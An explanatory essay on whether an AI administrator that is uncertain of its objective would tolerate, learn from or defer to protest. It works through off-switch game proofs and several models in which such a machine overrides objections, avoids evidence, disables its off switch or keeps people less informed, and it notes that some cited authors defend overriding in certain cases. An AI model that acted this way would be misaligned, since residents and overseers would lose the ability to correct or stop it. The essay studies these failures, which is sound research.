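# Would a governing AI that is unsure of its objective learn from protest?

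## What protest could tell a machine that governs

An AI administrator is an AI system with authority to choose and carry out public policy for a population. It might redraw bus routes, set school catchments or decide who gets public housing, without needing a human official to approve each decision. No government has one. Such a system matters to AI safety because it would need an objective, a quantity it tries to maximize, and nobody knows how to write down completely and correctly what a whole population wants.

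One proposal is to leave a governing AI unsure of its objective and have it learn what people want from what they do. A protest would then be evidence, so the AI would have a reason to allow it and sometimes a reason to give way to it. How far this reasoning holds is an open question. It may fail if the AI's model of people is wrong or if the protest is fake, and it may no longer apply once the AI becomes certain of its objective or a legislature fixes that objective permanently.

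### What governments have given AI to do

Diella was a chatbot on the Albanian government's services portal until September 2025, when the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". But the German broadcaster DW reported in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) that the president's decree did not list Diella among the ministers and instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A month after the launch there was no evidence that the system decided anything.

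Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the provisions anyway. The court refused on 8 October 2026 but stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). Its full reasoning, summarised in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), treats Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement, not as an office-holder or a ministry. Two judges dissented. Diella has yet to do most of that procurement work. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's own Media and Information Agency, Diella is still being prepared for it, and humans will continue to make the decisions.

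The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. Its role would be advisory, analysing decisions and giving technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. In April 2026 the government announced a plan to move half of its sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A minister or head of agency still leads each team that carries out the plan, and the teams set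 the targets, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

None of these systems resembles an AI administrator. Diella and the Emirati adviser do not choose policy. The Emirati agents may act without a clerk, but they will work within services that ministers run, so a resident angry about one of them would protest against the minister. There is no record of how a governing AI treats protest, so the argument has to start from theory.

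### An objective the machine is unsure of

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine looks for actions that can be expected to achieve it. For a bus network, the objective might be the lowest average travel time. A capable machine would then cut the slow route past the hospital, because few people ride it. The complaints that followed would not affect its decision, because the objective includes only travel time. Russell objects that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly.

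His alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The assistance game is a mathematical model of this, in which a machine serves a person's preferences but must learn them from what the person does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) build on the same principles in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, but note in a footnote that they adopt the utilitarian premise without endorsing it. That reservation matters more for a government than for a household robot, because many people think a state owes its citizens certain rights whatever the sum of preferences.

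A machine has objective uncertainty when it gives some probability to each of several candidates for its true objective. On its own, this uncertainty changes little about how the machine acts. Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that residents mainly want fast journeys and that they mainly want journeys without a change of bus. If it could never learn more about which is right, it would score each plan by the average of the two and act exactly like a machine that was certain of that average. Russell points out that averaging is no longer enough once more evidence about the true objective may arrive, because the machine may do better to wait, ask, or keep a plan reversible. So the uncertainty matters only if people's wishes can still reach the machine, and protest is one way they can.

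### The bus plan

Suppose a machine proposes to redraw a city's bus routes. It estimates a 30% chance that the plan harms residents on balance. It also estimates a 60% chance of a large protest if the plan is harmful and a 10% chance if it is not, since some people will march against almost any change. The machine publishes the plan, and a large protest follows.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and counting cases is the easiest way to see it. Imagine 1,000 plans like this one. Of these, 300 are harmful, and 180 of the 300 draw a large protest. The other 700 are not harmful, and 70 of them draw a protest all the same. That makes 250 protests, of which 180 concern a harmful plan. As a formula:

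P(harm given protest) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

A large protest raises the machine's estimate of the probability that a plan is harmful from 30% to 72%. Of the 750 plans that meet no large protest, 120 are harmful, so the absence of protest lowers the estimate to 16%. This holds only if people were free to march. If the machine bans demonstrations and the ban works, there is no large protest whether or not the plan is harmful, and the estimate stays at 30%.

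How much the machine learns from a protest depends on the ratio of 60% to 10%. Because a protest is six times as likely under a harmful plan as under a harmless one, seeing one multiplies the odds of harm by six, from 3:7 to 18:7. If the two chances had been equal, even the biggest march in the city's history would have left the odds at 3:7.

"Harmful on balance" also covers two different mistakes. The machine may be wrong about means, or whether the policy works. For example, its traffic model might assume a connection that the night buses always miss. Or it may be wrong about ends, or what people want. Residents might gladly spend ten more minutes on a bus that passes the hospital. Aristotle, whom Russell quotes, held that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means", and a machine with a fixed objective is in that position. It can still learn from protesters that its night timetable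 is broken, because that defeats its own goal, but it cannot learn from them that average travel time was the wrong thing to minimise. Real crowds will usually protest about both kinds of mistake at once, and the machine has to work out which kind each complaint is about.

### What the evidence is worth

The information value of a piece of evidence is how much an agent expects it to improve its decision. To calculate this for the bus plan, we can assume that a sound plan brings residents 10 units of benefit, a harmful one does them 10 units of harm, and dropping the plan does neither.

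If the machine goes ahead at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Suppose instead that it publishes the plan and waits. In the quarter of cases where a large protest comes, going ahead would have an expected value of 0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 10 = −4.4, so the machine drops the plan and gets zero. In the other three quarters it goes ahead, with an expected value of 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6.8. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 6.8 = 5.1. Seeing whether people protest is worth the difference of 1.1 units, all of it from dropping plans that draw a large protest.

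The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, this figure can never be negative. Write p(E) for the probability of seeing evidence E, and add up over everything the agent might see:

Sum over E of p(E) × (best expected value after learning E) ≥ (best expected value now)

Seeing the evidence before acting leaves an agent no worse off on average, because it can still do what it would have done anyway. It may also do better, because it can switch if the evidence favors another action.

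Good's theorem requires evidence to be free, in the strong sense that getting it changes neither the available options nor what the agent values. Protest seldom meets this condition for a governing machine. A march blocks roads, and while the machine waits to see whether one forms, residents keep riding the old routes. In the example, the machine benefits from waiting only if the combined losses from delay and disruption are less than 1.1 units. If they are greater, it would do better, by its own accounting, not to find out. The theorem therefore supports tolerating protest when these losses are small, but doesn't settle whether to tolerate it when they are large.

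The agent must also maximise expected value and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that we can take either for granted in AI. Agents built to give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer to avoid evidence, since evidence can mislead. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that admits any chance of updating wrongly will face some decision in which, by its own standards, it should refuse free information. Neth shows that such decisions exist, but not how often a city administration would face one.

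Good's guarantee covers only the result a machine expects, so a machine with a bad model of its citizens can expect to gain from evidence that makes its decisions worse. The machine here assumes that people march against 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If people in this city instead marched against 60% of all plans, good or bad, the machine would still put the value of waiting at 1.1 units. But it would be dropping 60% of its plans at random, and its average result would fall from 4 units to 1.6.

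### Tolerating, learning and deferring

People who say that a government "listened" to a protest may mean any of three different things. The government may have tolerated the protest by letting it happen, learned from it by changing its beliefs in response, or deferred to it by doing what the protesters asked.

If a plan's possible benefit is large enough, the machine can learn from a protest without deferring to it. Suppose the bus plan would bring 30 units if it is sound and would still lose only 10 if it is harmful. After a large protest the machine puts the chance of harm at 72%, just as before, but going ahead is now worth 0.28 × 30 − 0.72 × 10 = 1.2 units, compared with zero for dropping the plan. The machine therefore builds the routes, even though it has taken the protest fully into account and thinks the protesters are probably right. A rule that required it to drop any plan that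 met a large protest would lower its expected value from 18 units to 17.7, so it would reject the rule if it had the choice.

Neth points out that deferring gives a machine information but also reduces its options, because a machine that has truly deferred cannot proceed after a person says no. Good's theorem applies to an agent that gathers information and then chooses freely, so it does not support deference itself. The best-known proof that an uncertain machine will defer uses the off-switch game, in which a machine may act at once, stop itself, or let a person approve or stop the action. That proof needs an extra assumption about how reliably the person's answer reflects what the person wants.

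Tolerating protest is also separate from learning from it and deferring to it. Police can photograph a march, count the people and then clear the square. The government has then learned from the protest without tolerating it, though fewer people will come next time and the count will be less informative. A government can also permit a march every Saturday for a year and ignore it. And a statute might cancel any route change that draws 20,000 objections, so the machine would defer whether or not the objections had changed its beliefs. These differences matter a lot to protesters, because a machine could permit every protest, update correctly on each one and never give way, and still be consistent with Good's theorem.

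### Where evidence could come from

With no AI administrator to observe, every source of evidence is indirect, and the sources bear on different parts of the calculation.

Proofs about idealised machines can establish what follows if a machine maximises expected value, updates its beliefs correctly and has a sound model of people. Counterexamples can show which of these conditions a result needs. But the proofs cannot show that a real machine will meet the conditions. Most of them also concern one machine and one person, whereas a city has many residents who want incompatible things.

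Political science has more to offer on the 60% and the 10%, because they are claims about people. Signalling models of protest explain when a crowd would form more readily against a bad policy than a good one, chiefly because people have to give something up to march. Documented cases of paid or automated opinion show how the chance of protest against a good policy can rise from 10% towards 60%, until a protest no longer helps the machine tell good policies from bad ones. The history of moral change suggests that protest may also alter what the public wants, so that the quantity the machine is trying to estimate changes during the measurement.

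Experiments and voting records can show whether human officials learn from protest and whether they act on it. But officials want to be re-elected, and a machine need not, so a politician may yield to a crowd to win votes, whereas a machine would respond by revising a probability. Governments without free elections are therefore a useful comparison. Their rulers have weaker electoral motives and still need to find out what people are angry about, even if they also fear being overthrown.

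Tests of present AI systems are the only evidence about actual machines. They can show whether a model changes its answer when someone objects, and whether it yields to good reasons or merely to pressure. These tests relate only loosely to the theory, because nobody can inspect a language model and read off the probability it assigns to harm or the objectives it considers possible. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to one.

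## A proof that an uncertain machine accepts correction

Suppose a machine has the fixed objective of cutting average travel time, and the city council has a button that cancels its plans. A cancelled plan saves nobody any time, so the machine does better on its objective if the button never works. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the machine has an incentive to stop the button from working even without an instinct for self-preservation.

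One way to deal with this is to adjust the objective. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for an extra term that would make a machine accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead studied a machine that aims at whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. They asked when such a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

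### The three moves

The machine has one possible action, such as introducing a new set of bus routes, and it moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

If the routes go ahead, the payoff is U, the routes' value to the person, which may be negative. If the machine is switched off, the payoff is zero. The machine and the person receive the same payoff because the machine's only aim is the person's good. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

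The machine's incentive to wait is called Delta:

Δ = (expected value of waiting) − (expected value of acting or of stopping, whichever is larger)

Stopping is always worth zero. If Δ is positive, the machine does better to leave the decision to the person.

The sign of Δ depends on how the machine models the person. Suppose it treats being switched off as a random event that happens 30% of the time, whether the routes are good or bad. Waiting is then worth 70% of what acting is worth. The machine should act if acting has a positive expected value and stop if it has a negative one, so it never gains by waiting. An AI administrator that saw marches as random events, like bad weather, would be in the same position and would schedule around them without learning anything from them.

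### A person who never makes mistakes

In this game a rational person approves the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative for a machine facing such a person, and it is positive if the machine gives some probability to both the action being good and its being bad.

To see why, compare the three moves. Acting at once brings the good outcomes and the bad ones. Stopping gives up both. Waiting keeps the good outcomes and swaps every bad one for zero. So waiting beats acting by the harm it avoids, and it beats stopping by the benefit it keeps. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

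Δ = min[ P(U > 0) × average benefit when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average harm when U < 0 ]

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives a numerical example, which Neth retells, of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. The same numbers work for buses. Suppose the machine thinks the value of the new routes lies between −40 and 60, with every value in that range equally likely. Acting at once is worth the midpoint, 10. If the machine waits, there is a 60% chance that the routes are good and the person approves them, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that the person stops them, with a value of zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. This equals the expected harm avoided, a 40% chance of losing 20 on average.

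Confidence shrinks this incentive but doesn't remove it. Neth shifts the range to between −10 and 90, so that the machine is 90% sure the action is good. Acting is now worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the machine still prefers to wait, but only by half a unit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected value, since the person's answer is free evidence about whether U is above or below zero. Learning from the answer and deferring to it lead to the same action here, because after a "no" from someone who never makes mistakes, the machine would choose to stop even if it were allowed to carry on.

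### A person who sometimes does

Suppose instead that the machine is certain the routes are worth exactly 10. A person who never errs will approve them, so waiting and acting are worth the same. If the person approves good routes only 95% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5, and the machine should go ahead without asking. In general, if the machine is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational (Corollary 1).

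Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them with noisy rationality. People choose the better option more often than the worse one, and they err most when little is at stake. A parameter called beta sets the rate of error:

P(person approves) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

With β at 10, the person approves a plan worth 10 units about 73% of the time and a plan worth 30 units about 95% of the time. The person rejects equally harmful plans at the same rates. The error rate falls to zero as β approaches zero and rises toward 50% as β grows.

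Theorem 2 gives Δ for a fallible person when the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × (expected slope of the person's policy) − |μ| × P(correction)

The person's policy is the chance of approval for each value of U. Its slope is how fast that chance rises as the plan gets better, so a steep slope means the person's answers closely follow the plan's real value. The first term multiplies this slope by σ², which measures the machine's uncertainty. The term represents what the machine can learn from the person's answer.

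A correction happens when the person overrules the machine's best guess, either by stopping a plan it expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. The second term is the loss those corrections would cause if they were random. If the person's answers really are random, the slope is zero and only this loss remains.

Two machines each expect a plan to be worth 10 units, and each faces a person with β at 10. The first is very unsure, with a standard deviation σ of 30. Its first term is 9.9, and it expects a correction 39% of the time, for an expected loss of 3.9. Its Δ is 6.0, so it asks. The second machine has a σ of 5. Its first term is 0.5 and its expected loss from correction is 2.8, so its Δ is −2.3 and it builds the routes without asking.

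The second machine is still uncertain and still wants only the person's good. Russell summarises the result in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* by saying that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences has a "non-negative incentive to allow itself to be switched off". This matches Theorem 1 except that it omits the condition that the person is rational, and without that condition it is false.

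### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes refuse to be switched off. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red off switch". There is little uncertainty that the car should drive safely to school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly understand the problem, let alone respond to it well. In Theorem 2's terms, σ is low and β is high. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's capacity to reason.

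I doubt many people would give the toddler the switch. The example is troubling for government because the β in the formula is the machine's own estimate, and nothing in the theorem tests whether that estimate is fair. An AI administrator that had come to think residents were confused about bus networks, and that it was well informed, would withhold the switch from a city full of adults for the same reason.

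### Why not just make the machine more unsure?

Since Δ rises with σ, a designer might be tempted to program in more uncertainty than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified version of the game, where a designer builds a machine for a customer. The designer knows how tastes vary across customers but not what this customer wants, and the machine gets a noisy reading of this customer's tastes. The designer can make the machine more uncertain by telling it to treat the reading as less reliable than it is.

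This does strengthen the incentive to wait. But the machine produces the most value on average when its uncertainty matches what correct Bayesian updating would give, and any doubt beyond that reduces the value. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. A machine that discounts good evidence gets worse at picking what to propose, and a transport planner with thousands of possible route maps would have many ways to pick badly.

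The second bus machine shows another drawback. Suppose its σ of 5 is correct, but a designer makes it behave as if σ were 30. It then calculates that asking will gain it 6.0 units, so it asks. It actually loses 2.3 units each time, because the person vetoes more than a quarter of its plans, and nearly all of the vetoed plans were good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. That advice is sensible but hard to follow for a whole city, where nobody has a correct figure to compare the machine's uncertainty with.

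Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw 30 noisy choices by a person and then had to act, stop or defer. When the machine kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. Three methods that kept track of uncertainty, some more roughly than others, led to only slightly different decisions. So a rough estimate of its uncertainty may be enough for a machine to defer.

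### From an off switch to a march

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the off-switch game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. A protest against the bus plan fits this description.

| In the game | In the city |
|---|---|
| Act at once | Bring in the new routes and prevent or ignore any protest |
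| Wait | Publish the plan, permit protest, and drop the plan if a large protest comes |
| Switch itself off | Withdraw the plan unprompted |
| U | The plan's value to residents, compared with the old routes |
| The person presses the switch | A large protest |
| The person lets the action go ahead | No large protest |
| The person's policy | The chance of no large protest, for each value of U |
| β | How loosely protest follows harm |
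| Δ | What the machine expects to gain by permitting protest and obeying it |

Wängberg and colleagues also drop the bell curve and the particular formula for human error. In their version, waiting beats acting when the harm that people rightly prevent is greater than the benefit that they wrongly block. The earlier bus plan had a 30% chance of harm and stakes of 10 units either way. Protest stops 60% of harmful plans, which prevents 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 units of harm. It also stops 10% of sound plans, which loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 units of benefit. Waiting is therefore worth 1.1 units, the same as before. Waiting for a single resident who never made mistakes would be worth 3 units to the machine, so this crowd provides a little over a third of the value given by Theorem 1.

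The theorem carries over to protest, and it gives a machine a reason, unrelated to rights or fear of unrest, to permit a march. With Russell's numbers, banning the march would lower the machine's expected utility by 8 units. But applying the theorem to protest requires several assumptions, all of which are harder to satisfy in a city.

The first assumption is that the game has only one person, who holds the switch and whose good the machine is pursuing. In a city, 2,000 people who are about to lose the hospital bus may march against a plan that helps 200,000 others. The marchers are right about their own interests, but the machine may still be wrong to conclude from their march that the plan is bad for the city as a whole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work, and models with many people need separate treatment.

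The game also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting for the person's signal. In Russell's example, a delay that lost the city more than 8 units would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message between person and machine, the tie in Corollary 1 disappears, and a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

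Protesting also burdens residents, but waiting for protest can still be worth more than acting at once. Suppose that people march only when a plan would do more than 10 units of harm. In Russell's example, the machine then lets some mildly harmful plans through, and waiting is worth 17.5 instead of 18. Even if people marched only against plans that would do more than 30 units of harm, waiting would be worth 13.5, compared with 10 for acting at once. The machine loses relatively little because the harms that nobody marches against are the smaller ones.

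Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person whose choices aren't distorted by noise has no reason to deceive the machine, because the machine is trying to maximise that person's payoff and a lie would only misdirect it. But a resident who cares mostly about one street might gain by exaggerating, because the machine is maximising the good of the city. Misleading signals can invalidate the theorem's conclusion even with one person.

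The machine must also be able to describe its plan and wait before it does any harm, and then do what it described. It can wait a month to change a bus timetable, but not to order an evacuation. Even with a timetable, residents may not notice how the change affects them until they miss a connection, and by then the machine has already acted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge one more limit. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another, the machine might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are rational enough to be informative. This condition would be hard to meet in a city, where an AI administrator could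 also learn from ticket records, surveys and complaint lines. If it could learn everything from those that it could from a march, the proof would give it no reason to allow the march.

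## Models in which an uncertain machine still overrides people

An AI administrator whose only goal is to give residents what they want, but which is unsure what that is, could still build bus routes over their objections. Theorem 1 rules this out only when the person never errs, has all the machine's information and can answer with no downside. Several researchers have since relaxed these conditions, and even small departures from them can remove the machine's incentive to defer.

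### One wrong answer in eighty

Neth returns to the machine that estimates its plan's value at between −10 and 90 units, for which acting at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Neth now supposes that the person has a small probability e of saying "no" to a good plan, and the same probability of saying "yes" to a bad one.

The plan has a 90% chance of being good, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance of being bad, with an average value of −5. So:

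Value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

This drops below 40 once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If the machine expects more than about one wrong answer in eighty, it does better, by its own estimate, to act without deferring. The threshold is low because the machine is already confident. A correct "no" saves only 5 units on average, whereas a mistaken "no" loses 45. Neth adds that a similar case exists for any error rate above zero if the machine is confident enough. If it thought the value lay between −1 and 99, an error rate of about one in 10,000 would be enough.

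Neth considers several kinds of error: the machine may mishear, and people may lie strategically or deceive themselves about what they want. Crowds will err much more than 1.2% of the time. The crowd in the earlier bus example marches against 60% of harmful plans and 10% of sound ones, and deferring to it here would be worth only 36.25 units.

Neth thinks it unpromising to make the machine assume that people never mislead it, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of people. A governing AI that made this assumption would also take any faked protest as real.

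The exact figure of 1.2% depends on the harsh assumption that people are as likely to be wrong about a plan worth 90 units as about one worth 1. If we instead apply the noisy-rationality formula to the same range of values, the machine keeps deferring until the person's error rate reaches about 8%. The crowd in the bus example would still be over that limit, since it would be wrong 13% of the time.

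### Listening and going ahead anyway

If e is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 units, slightly less than acting at once. But the machine can also hear the answer and then decide for itself.

After a "no," the machine's estimate of the probability that the plan is bad rises from 10% to 84.5%. It still goes ahead, because the expected value of doing so is 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8 units, and stopping is worth zero. The machine learns from the objection but overrides it, as it did when the bus plan's possible benefit was 30 units.

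This also affects whether the machine would tolerate protest. It goes ahead whether the answer is "yes" or "no," so the answer has no information value for that decision. If a march blocked traffic for even an hour, the machine would do better to ban it, unless it expected to learn something useful for a later plan. In this model, the reason to permit protest disappears at the same error rate as the reason to yield to it.

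### Evidence a machine might refuse

An agent that doubts its own judgement may want to avoid even free evidence. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The agent can see the first toss before deciding whether to bet on the second. It can decline to bet, risk 1 unit to win 1, or risk 10 units to win 2.

Seeing heads should raise the agent's probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3. The small bet on heads is then worth 1/3 of a unit, and the large bet has an expected loss of 2 units. But the agent thinks it may overreact, becoming far too sure of heads and making the large bet. If it gives this a probability of r, the value of seeing the first toss is:

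(1 − r) × 1/3 − r × 2

This is negative if r is greater than 1/7, in which case the agent should refuse to look, even though the evidence is free, true and relevant. This holds whether or not the agent would in fact overreact, as long as it thinks it might.

People sometimes avoid evidence for similar reasons. Teachers mark essays without seeing the names, and some investors try not to check their shares every day. Neth also defends refusing to talk to a manipulative person, even one who says only true things. An administrator would likewise have a reason not to look at a vivid march if it expected the march to make it scrap the whole bus network when the evidence supported changing one route.

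The coin example has a fairly simple remedy, which is to remove the large bet. An agent that overreacts then makes the small bet, so seeing the first toss is worth 1/3 of a unit whatever the value of r. A rule limiting how much an administrator could change in response to a single protest might work the same way.

Caution about bad outcomes is harder to deal with, because many people are cautious and may want a machine that governs them to be cautious too. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that avoiding evidence can be commendable if the philosopher Lara Buchak is right that a certain form of risk-avoidance is rational. Citizens who asked for a cautious administrator might therefore get one with a principled reason to ignore them.

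### A machine that knows more than the crowd

In the models so far, the machine overrides people because it distrusts their answers or its own reaction to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that it may do so even when both sides are perfectly rational and want the same thing. In this game, each side can see something the other cannot.

In their main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has written either older code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unused is worth zero, and running it has these payoffs:

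| | Older code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks first. The person cannot see the code and has to decide from the averages. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the machine instead runs older code at once and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do. The gain comes from running older code on version 1.0, which the person would have wrongly refused.

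An administrator with ticket records and traffic sensors would often know things that residents don't. If its choices resembled this example, it would push through the plans whose worst case was mild and consult residents only on plans that could go badly wrong. Residents might object to many of the plans it pushed through, and their objections would be justified given what they knew.

Telling people more seems the obvious solution, but it can make the machine ask less often. In a variant of the example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

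| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The machine's best policy is to ask every time, and the expected payoff is 1. Once the person can see the full version number, the machine's best policy is to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3.

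The machine stops asking about type A code because the new information changes the person's answers. If it still asked every time, the person would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 1.1, because type B code has more at stake. Those answers are wrong for type A code, which gains 1 unit on version 1.0 and loses 2 on version 1.1. The new information makes the person and the machine better off overall, but the person loses the veto over type A code.

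Enough communication can remove the problem. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed, and that it never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything. When communication is limited, the effects are unpredictable, and letting the machine say more can make it defer less. Communication in a city would be limited, since an administrator could publish its whole traffic model but few residents could use it.

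A machine can also have an incentive to keep a person less informed. When it asks the person about only some plans, the fact that it asks is a clue. If the person ignores this clue, giving them better information can lower the payoff for both. Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but leave open how common they are outside small examples.

### When asking takes time

Consultation also takes time, which Freedman and Gleave (2022) add to the off-switch game in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*. (CIRL is an earlier name for assistance games, and corrigibility here means letting people switch the machine off.) They imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. It would never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. If a machine has to take this time into account, its best policy is sometimes to act without asking, even though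 it is uncertain and would still stop if told to.

Human error and delay can together lead the machine to override people, even when neither would alone. With Neth's range of −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.3 units if people err 0.5% of the time, and 40.2 units if they never err but the delay loses 0.3 units. The machine defers in either case. With both the errors and the delay, deferring is worth slightly less than the 40 units expected from acting at once, so the machine acts. An administrator could thus skip consultation even while believing that residents are right 99.5% of the time.

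One response is for the machine to ask only about small, simple steps, which people can judge accurately, but the number of questions then grows with the number of steps. It could instead ask about a whole plan, but Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer and more complicated. A resident can easily judge whether to move one bus stop, but few residents would attend a separate meeting for every stop. A single meeting about a ten-year plan would take less time, but the machine would have more reason to discount the residents' answers.

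Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the machine has one action worth −1 and another worth +1 but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to switch off. If it obeys, it gives up 99 chances to try the good action, so it drops the proposal but stays on. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the person also answer "wait." An order to switch off then implies that the machine has nothing useful left to do, so it has no reason to disobey.

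A protest can be ambiguous in the same way. A march against the bus plan might mean that the administrator should drop the plan, or that it should stop managing the buses altogether. An administrator that expected its later plans to do good would tend to assume the march was only about the plan. Residents would need a separate, unmistakable way to demand that it give up control.

These failures are fairly mild. In most of them the machine pauses or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected. Gleave, commenting on the work, preferred a machine that asks only when it is uncertain over one that asks about everything, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. This seems right for a household robot, but a city governed by such a machine would need some way to check the calibration.

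### Options people cannot rank

Some people have no settled preference. A resident may care about both a quick journey to work and a direct bus to the hospital, and be unable to say which matters more. Benavoli and colleagues model this as a person with two utility functions. When forced to choose, the person combines the two with a weight that varies slightly each time, so they may favour the new routes on Monday and the old ones on Tuesday.

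This person's answers look noisy to the machine even though they aren't mistakes, which gives the machine less reason to defer to them. The answers look noisiest when the two values conflict, so residents would seem least reliable on plans that involve hard trade-offs.

Benavoli and colleagues recover the original results by letting the person say that the options are incomparable. The old option then stays in place unless the new one is better in every respect. Residents can't express incomparability by marching or staying at home. If an administrator accepted such answers, very few changes to a bus network would pass, since almost every change makes some journeys worse.

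### When overriding would be right

The defence of all these machines is that they override people only when they expect this to be better for those people. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues to support a similar point, that when a person is not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows instructions literally. On this view, a machine that ignores a mistaken protest is working as intended.

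Neth grants that this reasoning looks acceptable if the machine has a reasonable prior (the beliefs it starts with), but with a strange prior it can look very bad. A machine that always deferred would spare designers from writing down a correct objective. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that the machine would still have an incentive to listen.

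*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more hopefully that a human attempt to shut a machine down is a credible signal that carrying on could be catastrophic, particularly if people can express how strongly they object. In Neth's model, a "no" can't signal catastrophe, because the machine's prior rules out any harm greater than 10 units.

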